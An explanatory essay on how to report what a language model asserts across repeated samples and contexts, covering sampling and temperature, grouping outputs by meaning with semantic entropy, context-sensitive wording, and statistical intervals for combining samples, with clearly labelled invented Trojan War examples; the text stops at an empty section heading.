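# Reporting what a language model asserts across multiple sampled outputs or contexts

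## What does it mean to say that "the model says p"?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes what might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people now routinely report what the models say, using the same grammar as for a person. When a historian says that the Trojan War took place, a listener can usually expect her to say so again tomorrow, in different words or to another audience. But a language model can give different answers when run twice on the same question, and its answer can also change with the wording, the language or the earlier conversation.

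"The model says p" is ambiguous in a way that "the historian says p" mostly is not. It can report a single output, summarise a count over many outputs, predict what the model will output in future conversations, or describe what the model takes to be true. Each of these needs different evidence because of how a model produces an answer.

### How a model produces an answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A token in the Claude models averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's developer *Glossary*. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write the result as a conditional distribution, P(next token | all the tokens so far). The software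 draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. A reply of a hundred tokens takes a hundred draws, and each draw changes the probabilities for later draws.

*Heads or Tails* (2025) distinguishes the network, which supplies the probabilities, from the sampling function, which takes those probabilities and a random number between 0 and 1 and returns a token. If the network gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 and "No" 0.3 after a yes-or-no question, a random number below 0.7 might yield "Yes" and a higher one "No". Two runs can therefore end in opposite answers even if only the random number differs.

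Developers can adjust the draw. The best-known control is temperature, written T, which divides the scores before the software turns them into probabilities. If z_v is the score of token v, then

$$P_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

*Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains that T = 1 leaves the learned distribution unchanged, and that as T approaches 0, nearly all the probability goes to the top token. In the example above, T = 0.5 would raise "Yes" from 70% to about 84%, and T = 2 would lower it to about 60%. A second control, top-p (or nucleus) sampling, removes the unlikely tail. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes it as keeping the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least p and drawing only from those.

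Setting the temperature to 0 does not make a commercial model fully repeatable, and Anthropic warns that identical inputs may still produce different outputs. Outside researchers also can't always choose the sampling settings. Anthropic's developer documentation excludes top-p for models released after Claude Opus 4.6, and a request that sets the temperature on Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). There are also newer controls, such as an "effort" level that governs how much work goes into a response.

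The other half of the input is the context, which is everything the model receives before it answers. It contains much more than the question the user typed. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for its programming interface, lists a system prompt (instructions from the developer about a goal or role), the earlier turns of the conversation, and descriptions of any tools the model may use. The interface normally does not store the conversation between requests, so the developer's software sends all of it again at each turn. The context window limits how much text fits, and for several Claude models launched in autumn 2026 the limit is a million tokens. Two people who type the same question into two products may be sending very different contexts without being able to see the difference.

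### The answer distribution

Most questions allow many wordings of one answer. "Yes", "It did happen" and a paragraph of cautious archaeology may all come to the same thing, and anyone counting answers has to group such outputs into content classes, sets of outputs that say the same thing in reply to the question. Once the classes are in place, a model in a given context c, at given settings s, has an answer distribution: the probability of each possible answer a. It is the sum of the probabilities of all the outputs y that belong to the class,

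$$P(a \mid c, s) = \sum_{y \in a} \; \prod_{t} P_s(y_t \mid c, y_{<t})$$

where y_t is the t-th token of the output and y_{<t} stands for the tokens before it. Many recent models write out a stretch of reasoning before they answer. In that case y includes the reasoning, and the sum runs over every line of reasoning that ends in a.

That sum has too many terms to compute. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) gets an exact figure by restricting the sum to a fixed list of answers and a fixed list of wordings for each, and cautions that the result is "not an unrestricted semantic belief distribution". More commonly, researchers estimate the sum by sampling repeatedly. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) sampled many continuations from the same point with fixed settings (T = 0.7, top-p of 0.9), then used a parser to assign each output an answer label, with a separate label for outputs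 that contained no usable answer.

Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, do the same for models that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface. They fix the prompt and settings, run the task N times, each in a fresh session with no history, map equivalent responses to one standard form, and count them. If n of the N responses give answer a, then n/N estimates its probability. They treat any one response as a single realisation of a random variable, so it shows that an answer has some probability but not whether that probability is 99% or 9%.

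Shanahan and colleagues consider a chatbot playing twenty questions, a game in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Suppose the chatbot is answering, the human gives up, and the chatbot names an object that fits all its earlier answers. If the human regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits those answers equally well. This happens because the object is selected when the final reply is sampled, not at the start of the game. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a web version of the game built to show this to students.

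Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge an exception, which is that a chatbot with a hidden monologue could write down an object there at the start of the game. Regenerating the last reply would then tend to return the same object, because the note is part of the context. But the object is still sampled, only earlier, so restarting the game from the beginning could still produce a different one.

### Four kinds of report

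Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked Google's gemini-3.1-flash-lite for the best music album ever, telling it to give the band and album with no explanation. They ran this prompt 50 times at each of three temperatures. At T = 0.8, 45 of the 50 answers were Pink Floyd's *The Dark Side of the Moon*, and the other five all named the same other album.

An *output report* states what one run produced, such as "in this run the model wrote that *The Dark Side of the Moon* is the best album." Anyone can check the report against the transcript. It makes no claim about the next run, which would have contradicted the model's answer five times in fifty.

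A *frequency report* states how often an answer occurred in a stated context, such as "45 of 50 samples named *The Dark Side of the Moon*", together with the prompt and the settings. Unlike a transcript, it requires someone to hold the context fixed and decide which outputs count as the same answer. Strictly, it covers only those 50 runs, but readers will nearly always take it as an estimate of the answer distribution, and so as a claim about further runs. That step assumes that the runs are independent draws, which, as Garcia-Lorite and Merino concede, outsiders cannot verify for a closed commercial model.

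In a *cross-context report*, the speaker claims that the model asserts p throughout a stated range of contexts. "Asked for the best album, the model names *The Dark Side of the Moon*" is such a claim because it mentions no particular prompt. It covers contexts that nobody has tried, and it is false. When the prompt no longer demanded a single album, the model produced ranked lists in which *Sgt. Pepper's Lonely Hearts Club Band* did best overall and *The Dark Side of the Moon* usually came third or fourth. When the prompt first gave the user's nationality as American, *Abbey Road* led with 32 of 50 at T = 0.8. *Abbey Road* also overtook *The Dark Side of the Moon* as the user's stated age rose from 60 to 70. The frequency report is still true, but it never supported the general claim.

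A *belief attribution* states that the model, or something it runs, holds p to be true or likely. It is only loosely related to a cross-context report, however wide the report's range. People can believe p and say the opposite, on stage or under pressure, and a recorded announcement repeats the same statement without believing it. Unlike a cross-context report, a belief attribution offers an explanation for the answers, which has consequences for other questions. For example, someone who believes that a war took place at Troy should not treat every trace of fighting there as impossible.

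Philosophers disagree about whether any language model meets the conditions for belief, and Millière and Buckner (2026) survey the dispute in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Some philosophers regard attributing beliefs to a model as a category error. Cappelen and Dever argue that the everyday practice of recognising an answer as an answer already justifies ascribing the beliefs that answering presupposes. The fact that models generate text by sampling tokens does not settle the dispute. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model only predicts tokens because developers trained it to predict them. Counting samples does not settle the dispute either, if only because changing the temperature changes the counts.

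### Variation within a context and between contexts

"The model is inconsistent" can describe two different findings. Within-context variation is the difference between samples drawn in the same context, like the 45 and the 5 in the album study. Between-context variation is the difference between the answer distributions of different contexts. The size of one is a poor guide to the size of the other. At T = 0.8, a prompt that described the user as female produced *The Dark Side of the Moon* in all 50 runs, so anyone who tested only that prompt would have seen no variation. A prompt that opened with the user's dislike of the album produced it in none. Raising the temperature from 0.8 to 2.0 with the original wording had a far smaller effect, reducing the count from 45 to 41.

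A model may also give the same answer every time within a context because of post-training, the further training that makes it a useful assistant. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* that post-training often collapses the range of answers onto a single dominant one. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that the collapse persists when researchers change the temperature, and that the same models can accurately describe the spread of answers they fail to produce. Fifty identical samples may therefore reflect the training procedure more than how well the answer would hold up under a different question.

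A model can have good reason to answer differently in different contexts. For example, a user who dislikes an album has given it a good reason to recommend another. A shift counts against a cross-context report when it follows an answer-preserving change, meaning a change of context that gives no reason to answer differently, such as a faithful paraphrase. By that standard, the problematic result in the album study is the shift between the ranked list and the single title, since the best album should presumably be at the top of the list. Deciding whether a change gives a reason to answer differently takes judgment about the question, and people can disagree.

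### An invented example: the Trojan War

The figures below are invented. They describe a test in which someone asks a model "Was the Trojan War a historical event?" in five contexts and draws 20 samples in each, with the same settings throughout. The class "Yes, in some form" includes every output according to which some real conflict lies behind the legend. All other outputs, from a flat no to a refusal to judge, are classed as "other".

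| Context | "Yes, in some form" | Other |
|---|---|---|
| The plain question | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| A paraphrase | 19 of 20 | 1 |
| The question in Greek | 18 of 20 | 2 |
| After the user insists that the war was pure legend | 4 of 20 | 16 |
| At the end of a long conversation about history | 17 of 20 | 3 |
| All five pooled | 78 of 100 | 22 |

We can make 100 output reports here, 22 of which would mislead anyone who took them for the model's usual answer. We can also make five accurate frequency reports, one for each context. The bottom row, "The model says yes 78% of the time," is misleading because it sounds like a sixth frequency report, though 78% is not the rate in any of the five contexts (100%, 95%, 90%, 20% and 85%). The figure also depends on which contexts the tester included. Without the insistent user, it would be 74 of 80, or 92.5%. With a second insistent user who had the same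 effect, it would be 82 of 120, or 68%.

A cross-context report looks more promising for the first three rows, where paraphrase and translation give no reason to change the answer and the counts barely change (the small differences may be chance). The fourth row is harder to interpret. A stranger's insistence is poor evidence about the Bronze Age, so the drop from 20 to 4 may show that the model does not hold to its answer. But the user may also have signalled that they want to discuss the war as a story, in which case a reply in that spirit need not be a change of position. How to interpret the long conversation depends on what was in it, which the table leaves out.

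It is even harder to infer what the model believes. The system may have some internal state of believing that the war was historical, with its replies deferring to the user in the fourth context. Or it may have no such state, and each reply may be only a likely continuation of the text before it. Both accounts fit all six rows. Someone writing up the test might report that the model says that the Trojan War happened, that it usually says so, that it says so unless the user objects, or that it believes so. Which of these reports is justified?

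## When do two outputs say the same thing?

The counts in the Trojan War table depend on how the tester grouped the outputs. The tester put outputs with no sentence in common into "Yes, in some form", and put a flat no in the same class as a refusal to judge. Another tester could have grouped the same hundred outputs differently and reported different counts. One person can sort a hundred outputs by reading them, but researchers who sample thousands need a rule that software can apply. The best-known rule comes from attempts to detect when a model is making up its answers.

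### Grouping outputs by entailment

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) observe in *Semantic Uncertainty* that a model that alternates between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" is uncertain only about wording. They proposed *semantic entropy*, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The method has four steps.

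The researchers first sample several answers to one question in one context. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten, changing only the random seed.

Next, they test pairs of answers for entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two answers count as equivalent if each entails the other. The test takes the question into account because a short answer such as "Paris" is not a statement on its own and entails nothing. In reply to "What is the capital of France?", it means "The capital of France is Paris." Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned to label pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 and prompted it with the question and both answers.

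In the third step, software groups the answers into clusters, which are content classes. It compares each answer in turn with the first member of every existing cluster, and an answer that matches none of them starts a new cluster.

Finally, the researchers compute the entropy of the clusters, which measures how spread out the answers are:

$$SE = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

Here p(c) is the probability of cluster c, or simply its share of the samples when the token probabilities are unavailable.

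Suppose someone asks a model ten times whether the Trojan War was a historical event. Seven answers say that some real conflict lies behind the legend, two say that the war is pure legend, and one says that the evidence cannot settle the matter. (These figures are invented too.) The entropy is

$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

The entropy is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It would be 0 if all ten answers were in one cluster, and ln 10, about 2.30, if each were in its own cluster. If all ten outputs were worded differently, the entropy over wordings would also be 2.30, even though seven of them agree.

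The score would still be 0.80 if the seven answers had been that the war was pure legend. Entropy measures the spread of the answers, not their content, so anyone reporting what a model says needs the clusters themselves.

Ten samples can also miss a rare answer. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that entropy computed from ten samples is on average too low for this reason. They borrow a correction from ecology, where researchers use the number of species seen only once to estimate how many a survey missed. If n samples fall into k classes and f₁ of those classes have a single member, one estimate of the true number of classes is kn/(n − f₁). For the ten Trojan War answers, the estimate is 3 × 10/9, or about 3.3, which weakly suggests that the sample missed a fourth answer.

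Farquhar and colleagues tested whether high semantic entropy predicts wrong answers, using five sets of questions and six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Their measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed over wordings. Those models are now several generations old, so the figures may not apply to current ones. With any model, semantic entropy misses a mistake that is repeated in every sample, because the entropy is then 0.

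### Where the grouping fails

For someone reporting answers, the accuracy of the clusters matters more than how well they predict mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generations by hand and found that their entailment test was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports 94% clustering accuracy in an audit of 100 questions with ten responses each. These figures are good, but they come from short factual questions, whose answers leave little room for dispute about what they say.

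*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the two errors software can make when grouping outputs. It can split outputs that give the same answer, which makes a model look less consistent than it is, or merge outputs that give different answers, which makes the model look more consistent than it is.

Outputs that give the same answer can be split into different clusters even when the entailment test makes no errors. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes a set of samples that nearly all named Canberra as the capital of Australia, but several added invented details about its region or history. A bare "Canberra" does not entail those details, so the test correctly found no equivalence, and the entropy rose to nearly its maximum. The remedy was to extract a short answer from each output and cluster the short answers.

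In other cases the entailment model is wrong. "It is Paris" and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris" are equivalent replies by any standard. But *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) found that entailment models gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length.

Programs that compare sentences by general similarity can merge outputs that say different things. When Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in an answer, such a program still gave the two versions a similarity score of 0.91. Entailment models sometimes merge too much too. *Anchor and Check* (2026) reports that 8% of 200 merged pairs clearly should not have been merged.

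Hoche and colleagues trained a replacement on pairs of answers to the same question, treating any two correct answers as equivalent. The replacement improved existing uncertainty measures in 120 of 126 comparisons. The assumption suits questions with one right answer, such as "What is the capital of France?" It would fail for "Name a French city", where "Lyon" and "Lille" are both correct but mean different things. McCabe and colleagues used a question set in which one question has 722 acceptable answers.

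If one output means the same as a second, and the second means the same as a third, then the first and third should also match, but a judge's verdicts may not follow this rule. Suppose a judge accepts "about 1180 BC" and "about 1200 BC" as the same date for the fall of Troy, and also "about 1200 BC" and "about 1220 BC", but rejects "about 1180 BC" and "about 1220 BC". *VISTA* (2026), an audit of models that handle images and text, groups outputs connected by any chain of matches, so all three dates would be in one class. Under the procedure of Farquhar and colleagues, the number of classes would depend on the order of the outputs, with one class if "about 1200 BC" came first and two if "about 1180 BC" came first.

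### Choosing the grain

People can reasonably disagree about whether two outputs belong in the same cluster. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some outputs gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998, and the software put them in separate clusters. Farquhar and colleagues thought the difference probably did not matter for that question but would matter elsewhere. "1998" is less specific than "1 October 1998" but does not conflict with it. Someone has to decide how small a difference is enough to separate two outputs, and this threshold is the *grain* of the classes.

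The grain can change the result as much as a change of model might. Here are the ten invented Trojan War answers again, grouped in three ways:

| How the tester groups the answers | Class sizes | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Some real conflict; anything else | 7, 3 | 0.61 |
| Some real conflict; pure legend; cannot be settled | 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 |
| One real war; several conflicts merged by tradition; pure legend; cannot be settled | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 |

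*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) explicitly defines which outputs count as the same, using a "collapsing function" that assigns every possible output to one of a finite set of classes. In *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025), two multiple-choice responses match if they select the same option, and two mathematical responses match if their final answers are equal, whatever the reasoning. For medical questions, *Calibrated?* (2026) groups answers that recommend the same drug or the same class of drug. That may be fine for studying how models approach a condition, but a pharmacist would want finer distinctions. The paper acknowledges that several groupings may be valid, depending on the level of abstraction.

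The question asked is usually the best guide to whether two outputs say the same thing. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) defines two outputs as equivalent if they express the same answer to the question. By that definition, "Paris" and "Paris, the seat of government" match as replies to "What is the capital of France?", although only the longer one entails the other. The extra phrase is still a claim, and it can be false. "Amsterdam, the seat of government" names the right capital of the Netherlands but the wrong seat of government, which is The Hague. That mistake matters if the tester is checking everything the model asserts rather than just its answer about the capital.

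Choosing the grain before seeing the outputs is safer, because a tester who chooses it afterwards can make a model look as consistent as they like. Recording fine classes first also helps, because testers can merge them later. If they record only "yes", readers can't tell whether an output described one war or several conflicts.

### Splitting long answers into claims

Two paragraphs about Troy may give the same date but different causes, and each may include details that the other omits. We can't usefully judge whether they say the same thing until we break them into single claims.

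Farquhar and colleagues did this with 150 factual claims that software extracted from 21 short biographies by GPT-4. For each claim, they had a model write six questions that the claim could answer, and then had GPT-4 answer each question three more times. The questions were meant to keep the answers on the same topic, since a regenerated sentence might describe the person's family in one version and their profession in the next. They computed the entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim and averaged it over the six questions. Writing well-targeted questions was the hardest step and the main source of errors.

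These answers come from new contexts, so they are evidence of how stable a claim is under questioning, not of how often it appears in biographies. To report how often it appears, a tester should mark each original output as asserting the claim, denying it or leaving it out. If six of ten essays identify Troy with the site at Hisarlik and four never mention the site, the tester should report six assertions and four omissions, and the essays don't contradict each other on this point.

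Splitting an output into separate claims can also create claims that weren't in it. "If the Hittite letters refer to Troy, there was probably a war" does not assert that there was probably a war, so the condition has to stay attached to the claim.

### Hedges, refusals and "it depends"

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a clustering prompt that ignores expressions of uncertainty, so it groups "I guess Paris is the capital of France" with "Paris is the capital city of France". This is reasonable if the aim is to count how often the model names each city. But "There was a Trojan War" and "There may have been a Trojan War" are different claims, and recording both only as "yes" hides that difference. Recording the hedge in a separate column preserves both the answer and the uncertainty expressed.

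Wordy refusals caused most of the clustering errors in the audit of 100 questions, because the entailment model scattered them across several clusters. For GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues set the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available". That rule may do no harm for their purpose, which was to flag unreliable claims. But it would be badly misleading as a description of what the model says, since a model that replies "unknown" ten times is consistent.

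Human raters can get this wrong too, even when they agree. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reviewed 468 replies that contained clarification or refusal language and reclassified 247 of them as abstentions. Many only asked for missing information, such as which sports team the user meant, but raters had marked them as incorrect answers. Two raters had both labelled 19 of these replies, and both had marked all 19 as incorrect. Replies that expressed doubt but still offered a candidate answer kept their original label.

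"I don't know", "I won't discuss that" and "Which team do you mean?" don't answer the question, and a tester who records them separately learns why the model didn't answer. "Nobody knows" counts as an answer, because it is a claim about the state of the evidence and can be false.

An output that begins "It depends" may belong in any of these classes, depending on what follows. If the output is only "It depends what you mean by the Trojan War", it is a request for clarification. If it continues "a ten-year siege over Helen, no; a war at Troy that gave rise to the legend, yes", it is an answer and belongs under "Yes, in some form". An output that gives a different answer for each of two conditions, without saying which one holds, needs a class for conditional answers.

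### The same sentence in different contexts

The outputs so far all answered one question in one context. A cross-context report compares outputs from different contexts, where the same sentence can say different things. For example, "I went to Ottawa" is about whoever says it. Philosophers of language have argued for decades about how many other words behave like "I", and some of their tests are useful here.

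Cappelen and Lepore, in *A Tall Tale*, describe two such tests. In the first, someone in a different context reports what a speaker said by reusing the speaker's words. If Sarah-Jane says "I went to Ottawa", Rich cannot truly say "Sarah-Jane said that I went to Ottawa", because when he says "I", it refers to him. Such a report is *disquotational*, and words whose meaning shifts between contexts tend to make it false. The second test combines two statements into one. Even if "Yesterday John left" and "Yesterday Bill left" were both true when people said them, someone who says "Yesterday John and Bill left" may be wrong, since the original speakers may have meant different days.

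For reports of speech, the second test is whether we can give a *collective report* of the form "A and B both said that p", with the same p for both.

Cappelen and Lepore disagree with the common view of "tall". Most people would say that its standard shifts, since a tall basketball player is much taller than a tall man. Cappelen and Lepore think that both tests succeed for "tall". A person who hears "Rudolf is tall" can report that the speaker said that Rudolf is tall, without knowing that Rudolf is a giraffe. We can also say that Mount Everest, the Empire State Building and the basketball player Kobe Bryant are all tall, even if the original speakers were comparing mountains, buildings and players. Cappelen and Lepore conclude that "tall" has one meaning throughout. In their view, only what speakers convey by using the sentence varies, and they can convey many things at once.

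Contextualists, who think that many ordinary words depend on context, reply that the tests are too easy to pass. Leslie (2007), in *Moderately Sensitive Semantics*, imagines John, who says "I'm ready" when friends ask about dinner. The next day he has a job interview for which he is hopelessly unprepared. If his adviser tells the interviewers that John said he was ready, the report is false, though it repeats John's own word. Even if Mary's friend has truly said that Mary is ready for her interview, the adviser cannot combine that statement with John's and say that both are ready.

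Cappelen and Lepore answer that such cases track what speakers convey, and point to contexts where nobody knows or cares what John was ready for. Leslie replies that they treat "nearby" differently. They still count it as context-sensitive, even though someone who hears a stranger say on the phone that there is a river nearby can report that she said so without knowing where she is. So a report can succeed because listeners silently take the missing detail from the original speaker's situation.

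Wieland (2010) similarly argues in *Context Sensitivity and Indirect Reports* that people report speech to pass on what the speaker meant, rather than to repeat the words as a tape recorder does. In one example, Anne says "The apple is red" twice, once while sorting apples by skin colour and once after cutting open an apple whose flesh a fungus has stained red. A hungry person in a dark kitchen asks whether an apple is red and hears that Anne said it was. If Anne was talking about the fungus, the report misrepresents what she meant.

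Cappelen and Lepore accept that what someone said can depend on who is reporting it. Clapp (2016), reviewing their book *Liberating Content*, objects that this makes "said that" context-sensitive, by the same kind of argument they reject elsewhere. We can report a model's outputs without settling that dispute. A failed report or collection is good evidence that the outputs differ in content, but they may still differ when it succeeds, as "ready" and "red" show.

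Suppose one user asks a chatbot about a mild cough, another asks about buying a laptop shortly before a sale, and both receive the reply "You should wait a week." Software that compares the sentences would group them together, but the two replies express different claims. The first is about seeing a doctor and the second is about buying a laptop, and "should" is relative to a different aim in each. "The model told both users to wait a week" is true, but it doesn't identify a claim that the replies share. "The model says that you should wait a week" would be a wrong report to a third person, because "you" would refer to that person.

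The word "best" in the album study raises the same problem less obviously. When the prompt gives the user's age as 70 and the model names *Abbey Road*, it may be naming the best album for a 70-year-old. That would not conflict with naming *The Dark Side of the Moon* to a 60-year-old. The two outputs do conflict if both are about the best album regardless of the user's age.

Opposite words can also mean the same thing. Answering "Yes" to "Did a real war lie behind the legend?" means at least roughly the same as answering "No" to "Is the legend wholly invented?"

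The remedy for all these cases is to rewrite each answer as a sentence that means the same in any context before classifying it. Examples are "The user with the cough should wait a week before seeing a doctor" and "*Abbey Road* is the best album for a listener of 70". Leslie's informal poll supports this approach: people readily heard "ready" as shifting between contexts, but overwhelmingly could not hear "tall for a pregnant giraffe that is standing up straight" that way. The rewriting takes judgment, and if the transcript doesn't show what "best" meant, the output should be classified as unclear.

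### Quotation, fiction and assigned roles

An output can contain a claim without endorsing it. "Herodotus wrote that Helen never reached Troy" commits the model only to a claim about Herodotus. If the output adds "and he was probably right", it also endorses the claim about Helen. A reader can tell these two outputs apart without deciding whether a model can assert anything at all.

Automated judges can confuse mentioning an error with asserting it. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a system of cooperating language-model agents. When one agent reported another's mistake, the judge counted it as the reporting agent's own error. Scoring asserted and mentioned errors separately addresses this, but the distinction was hard to apply consistently. In later runs, one of the main results changed with the choice of judge and the wording of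 its prompt.

One way to tell whether a model is asserting a sentence itself is to imagine a user replying "That's false." If the model could fairly point to something in the transcript and answer that it was only saying what Herodotus wrote, or what happens in the story, the sentence should be attributed to the source or the story. "Achilles killed Hector" is correct in a summary of the *Iliad* but out of place in a list of documented Bronze Age deaths. The relevant context may come many turns earlier, as in a user's request for a bedtime story, so a judge that sees only the last reply will miss it.

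This matters for the fourth row of the Trojan War table, where the user insisted that the war was pure legend and 16 of 20 outputs fell under "other". If ten of those 16 simply retold the legend at the user's invitation, only the other six might contradict the model's earlier answer. Those retellings need a separate class because they neither affirm nor deny that there was a war.

Assigned roles are harder to classify, because developers routinely give models roles. A system prompt may name the model Max and make it a friendly history tutor, but its answers about Troy still count as assertions. But if the prompt makes it a priest of Apollo inside the besieged city, anyone could predict from the role alone that it will treat the war as real. When the role determines the answer, the output shows how the model plays the part and should be classed with fiction.

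Many roles fall in between. A "sceptical historian" has to weigh the evidence, but "sceptical" already suggests one answer. A tester can label such outputs separately and report the count with and without them, so that readers who disagree about the role can still use the figures.

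## How should several samples from one context be combined?

Suppose a tester asks a model 50 times, in one context, whether the Trojan War was a historical event, and then sorts the outputs into content classes. Forty-six outputs contain the claim that some real conflict lies behind the legend, three that the war is pure legend, and one that the evidence cannot settle the matter. (All the Trojan War figures in this section are invented.) The tester could report only the most common answer, report it only if its share passes some threshold, list all three counts, or describe the spread of answers in a sentence or two. These options discard different amounts of information.

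### The most common answer

The best-known rule is to take a vote. In self-consistency, a method Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model works through the same problem several times and the software returns the answer that most attempts reach. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) classes it among methods for choosing which output to give the user. Self-consistency is meant to find correct answers, and a rule that does this well can still describe a model poorly.

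Suppose 8 of 20 attempts at a maths problem reach the correct answer, 126, and the other 12 contain different slips that lead to 12 different numbers. The vote returns 126, as the user would want. But "the model says 126" describes the model poorly, because someone who asks once would get a wrong answer 60% of the time.

Reporting only the most common answer also omits how many samples agree, which could be 11 of 20 or all 20. The winner can depend on how finely the tester groups the answers, because similar answers can split the vote. Suppose four of ten outputs say that the Trojan War is pure legend, three say that there was one real war, and three say that tradition merged several conflicts. "Pure legend" wins, but if the tester merges the last two classes into "some real conflict", that class wins by six to four.

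With few samples, the vote may not find the model's most probable answer. If a model answers "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4, "no" wins a vote of five samples about 32% of the time. With 25 samples it wins about 15% of the time, and with 101 samples about 2%.

### Thresholds and small samples

A tester who wants "the model says p" to mean more than "p was the most common answer" can require a supermajority, such as 90% of samples. But the share of samples that give an answer only estimates the model's probability of giving it. A model that gives an answer with probability 0.85 will give it in at least 18 of 20 samples about 40% of the time, so it will often pass a 90% test that it should fail.

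Even unanimous samples leave a surprising amount of room for other answers. If the model gives some other answer with probability d, the chance that 20 independent samples all agree is (1 − d)²⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$d = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

A unanimous result from 20 samples is compatible with a dissent rate of up to 14%. This is a one-sided 95% bound, meaning that if the true rate were any higher, a unanimous result would occur less than 5% of the time. The bound falls slowly as the number of samples grows.

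| Unanimous samples | Dissent rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

At this level of confidence, 20 samples cannot establish that a model gives an answer at least 90% of the time, even if they all agree. A 90% threshold requires 29 unanimous samples, and a 95% threshold requires 59.

When some samples disagree, the tester can give an interval. One good choice for small samples is the Wilson interval. If an answer has a share p̂ of n samples, the interval runs between the two values of

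$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 46 of 50 samples, the interval is about 81% to 97%. A simpler textbook formula drops the terms in z²/n and gives about 84% to 99.5%, but for 20 out of 20 it gives an interval of zero width, as if 20 samples had proved that the model never answers otherwise. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many samples. With 184 of 200, which is the same share of 92%, the Wilson interval is 87% to 95%.

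These calculations assume independent draws, and they cover only the context that the tester sampled.

A threshold also discards information the tester already has. At a threshold of 90%, an answer given in 44 of 50 samples fails and one given in 46 passes, although the two results hardly differ. For a single question with a few classes, reporting the counts takes no more space than reporting a verdict, and readers can apply whatever threshold they like.

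### Describing the whole distribution

Counts work less well when the outputs are long or when the answers differ for a reason that the counts don't show. Baan and colleagues use a set of real search questions, many of them ambiguous. For example, "Who is the female singer on Gimme Shelter?" has two correct answers, because Merry Clayton sang on the recording and Lisa Fischer sang it on tour. If six samples named Clayton and four named Fischer, the counts would look like doubt about a fact. A written summary could distinguish the outputs about the recording from those about the tour.

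Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026), in *SelfReflect*, propose a test of whether a summary of several samples is faithful to them. They imagine asking a model for the main city of France. Most of its possible answers are Paris, some with details about government or commerce, but a few are Marseille or Toulouse. A good summary would mention all three cities and make clear that Paris is by far the most likely. It would leave out Orléans, which none of the answers mention.

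Their criterion is that someone who reads the summary should be able to predict the model's next answer as well as someone who reads all the samples. They state this in terms of *mutual information*, which measures how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(Y; Z) = E\left[\log \frac{p(Y,Z)}{p(Y)\,p(Z)}\right]$$

This is 0 if Y and Z are unrelated. Let A⁽¹⁾ to A⁽ᴺ⁾ be N sampled answers, S a summary of them, and B a further answer to the same question. The summary is ideal if

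$$I(A^{(1:N)}; B) = I(S; B)$$

Kirchhof and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to p(B | A⁽¹⁾, …, A⁽ᴺ⁾) = p(B | S), so the samples and the summary lead to the same predictions.

Independent samples help us predict the next answer because we don't know the answer distribution, and each sample is evidence about it. In the same way, tosses of a coin with an unknown bias help us predict the next toss. Only the numbers of heads and tails matter, not their order. If we only want to predict which class the next answer will fall into, a table of counts therefore keeps all the relevant information from independent samples. Reporting only the most common answer loses some of it, because an answer given in 11 of 20 samples should lead to a different prediction from one given in all 20.

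### The masked-word test

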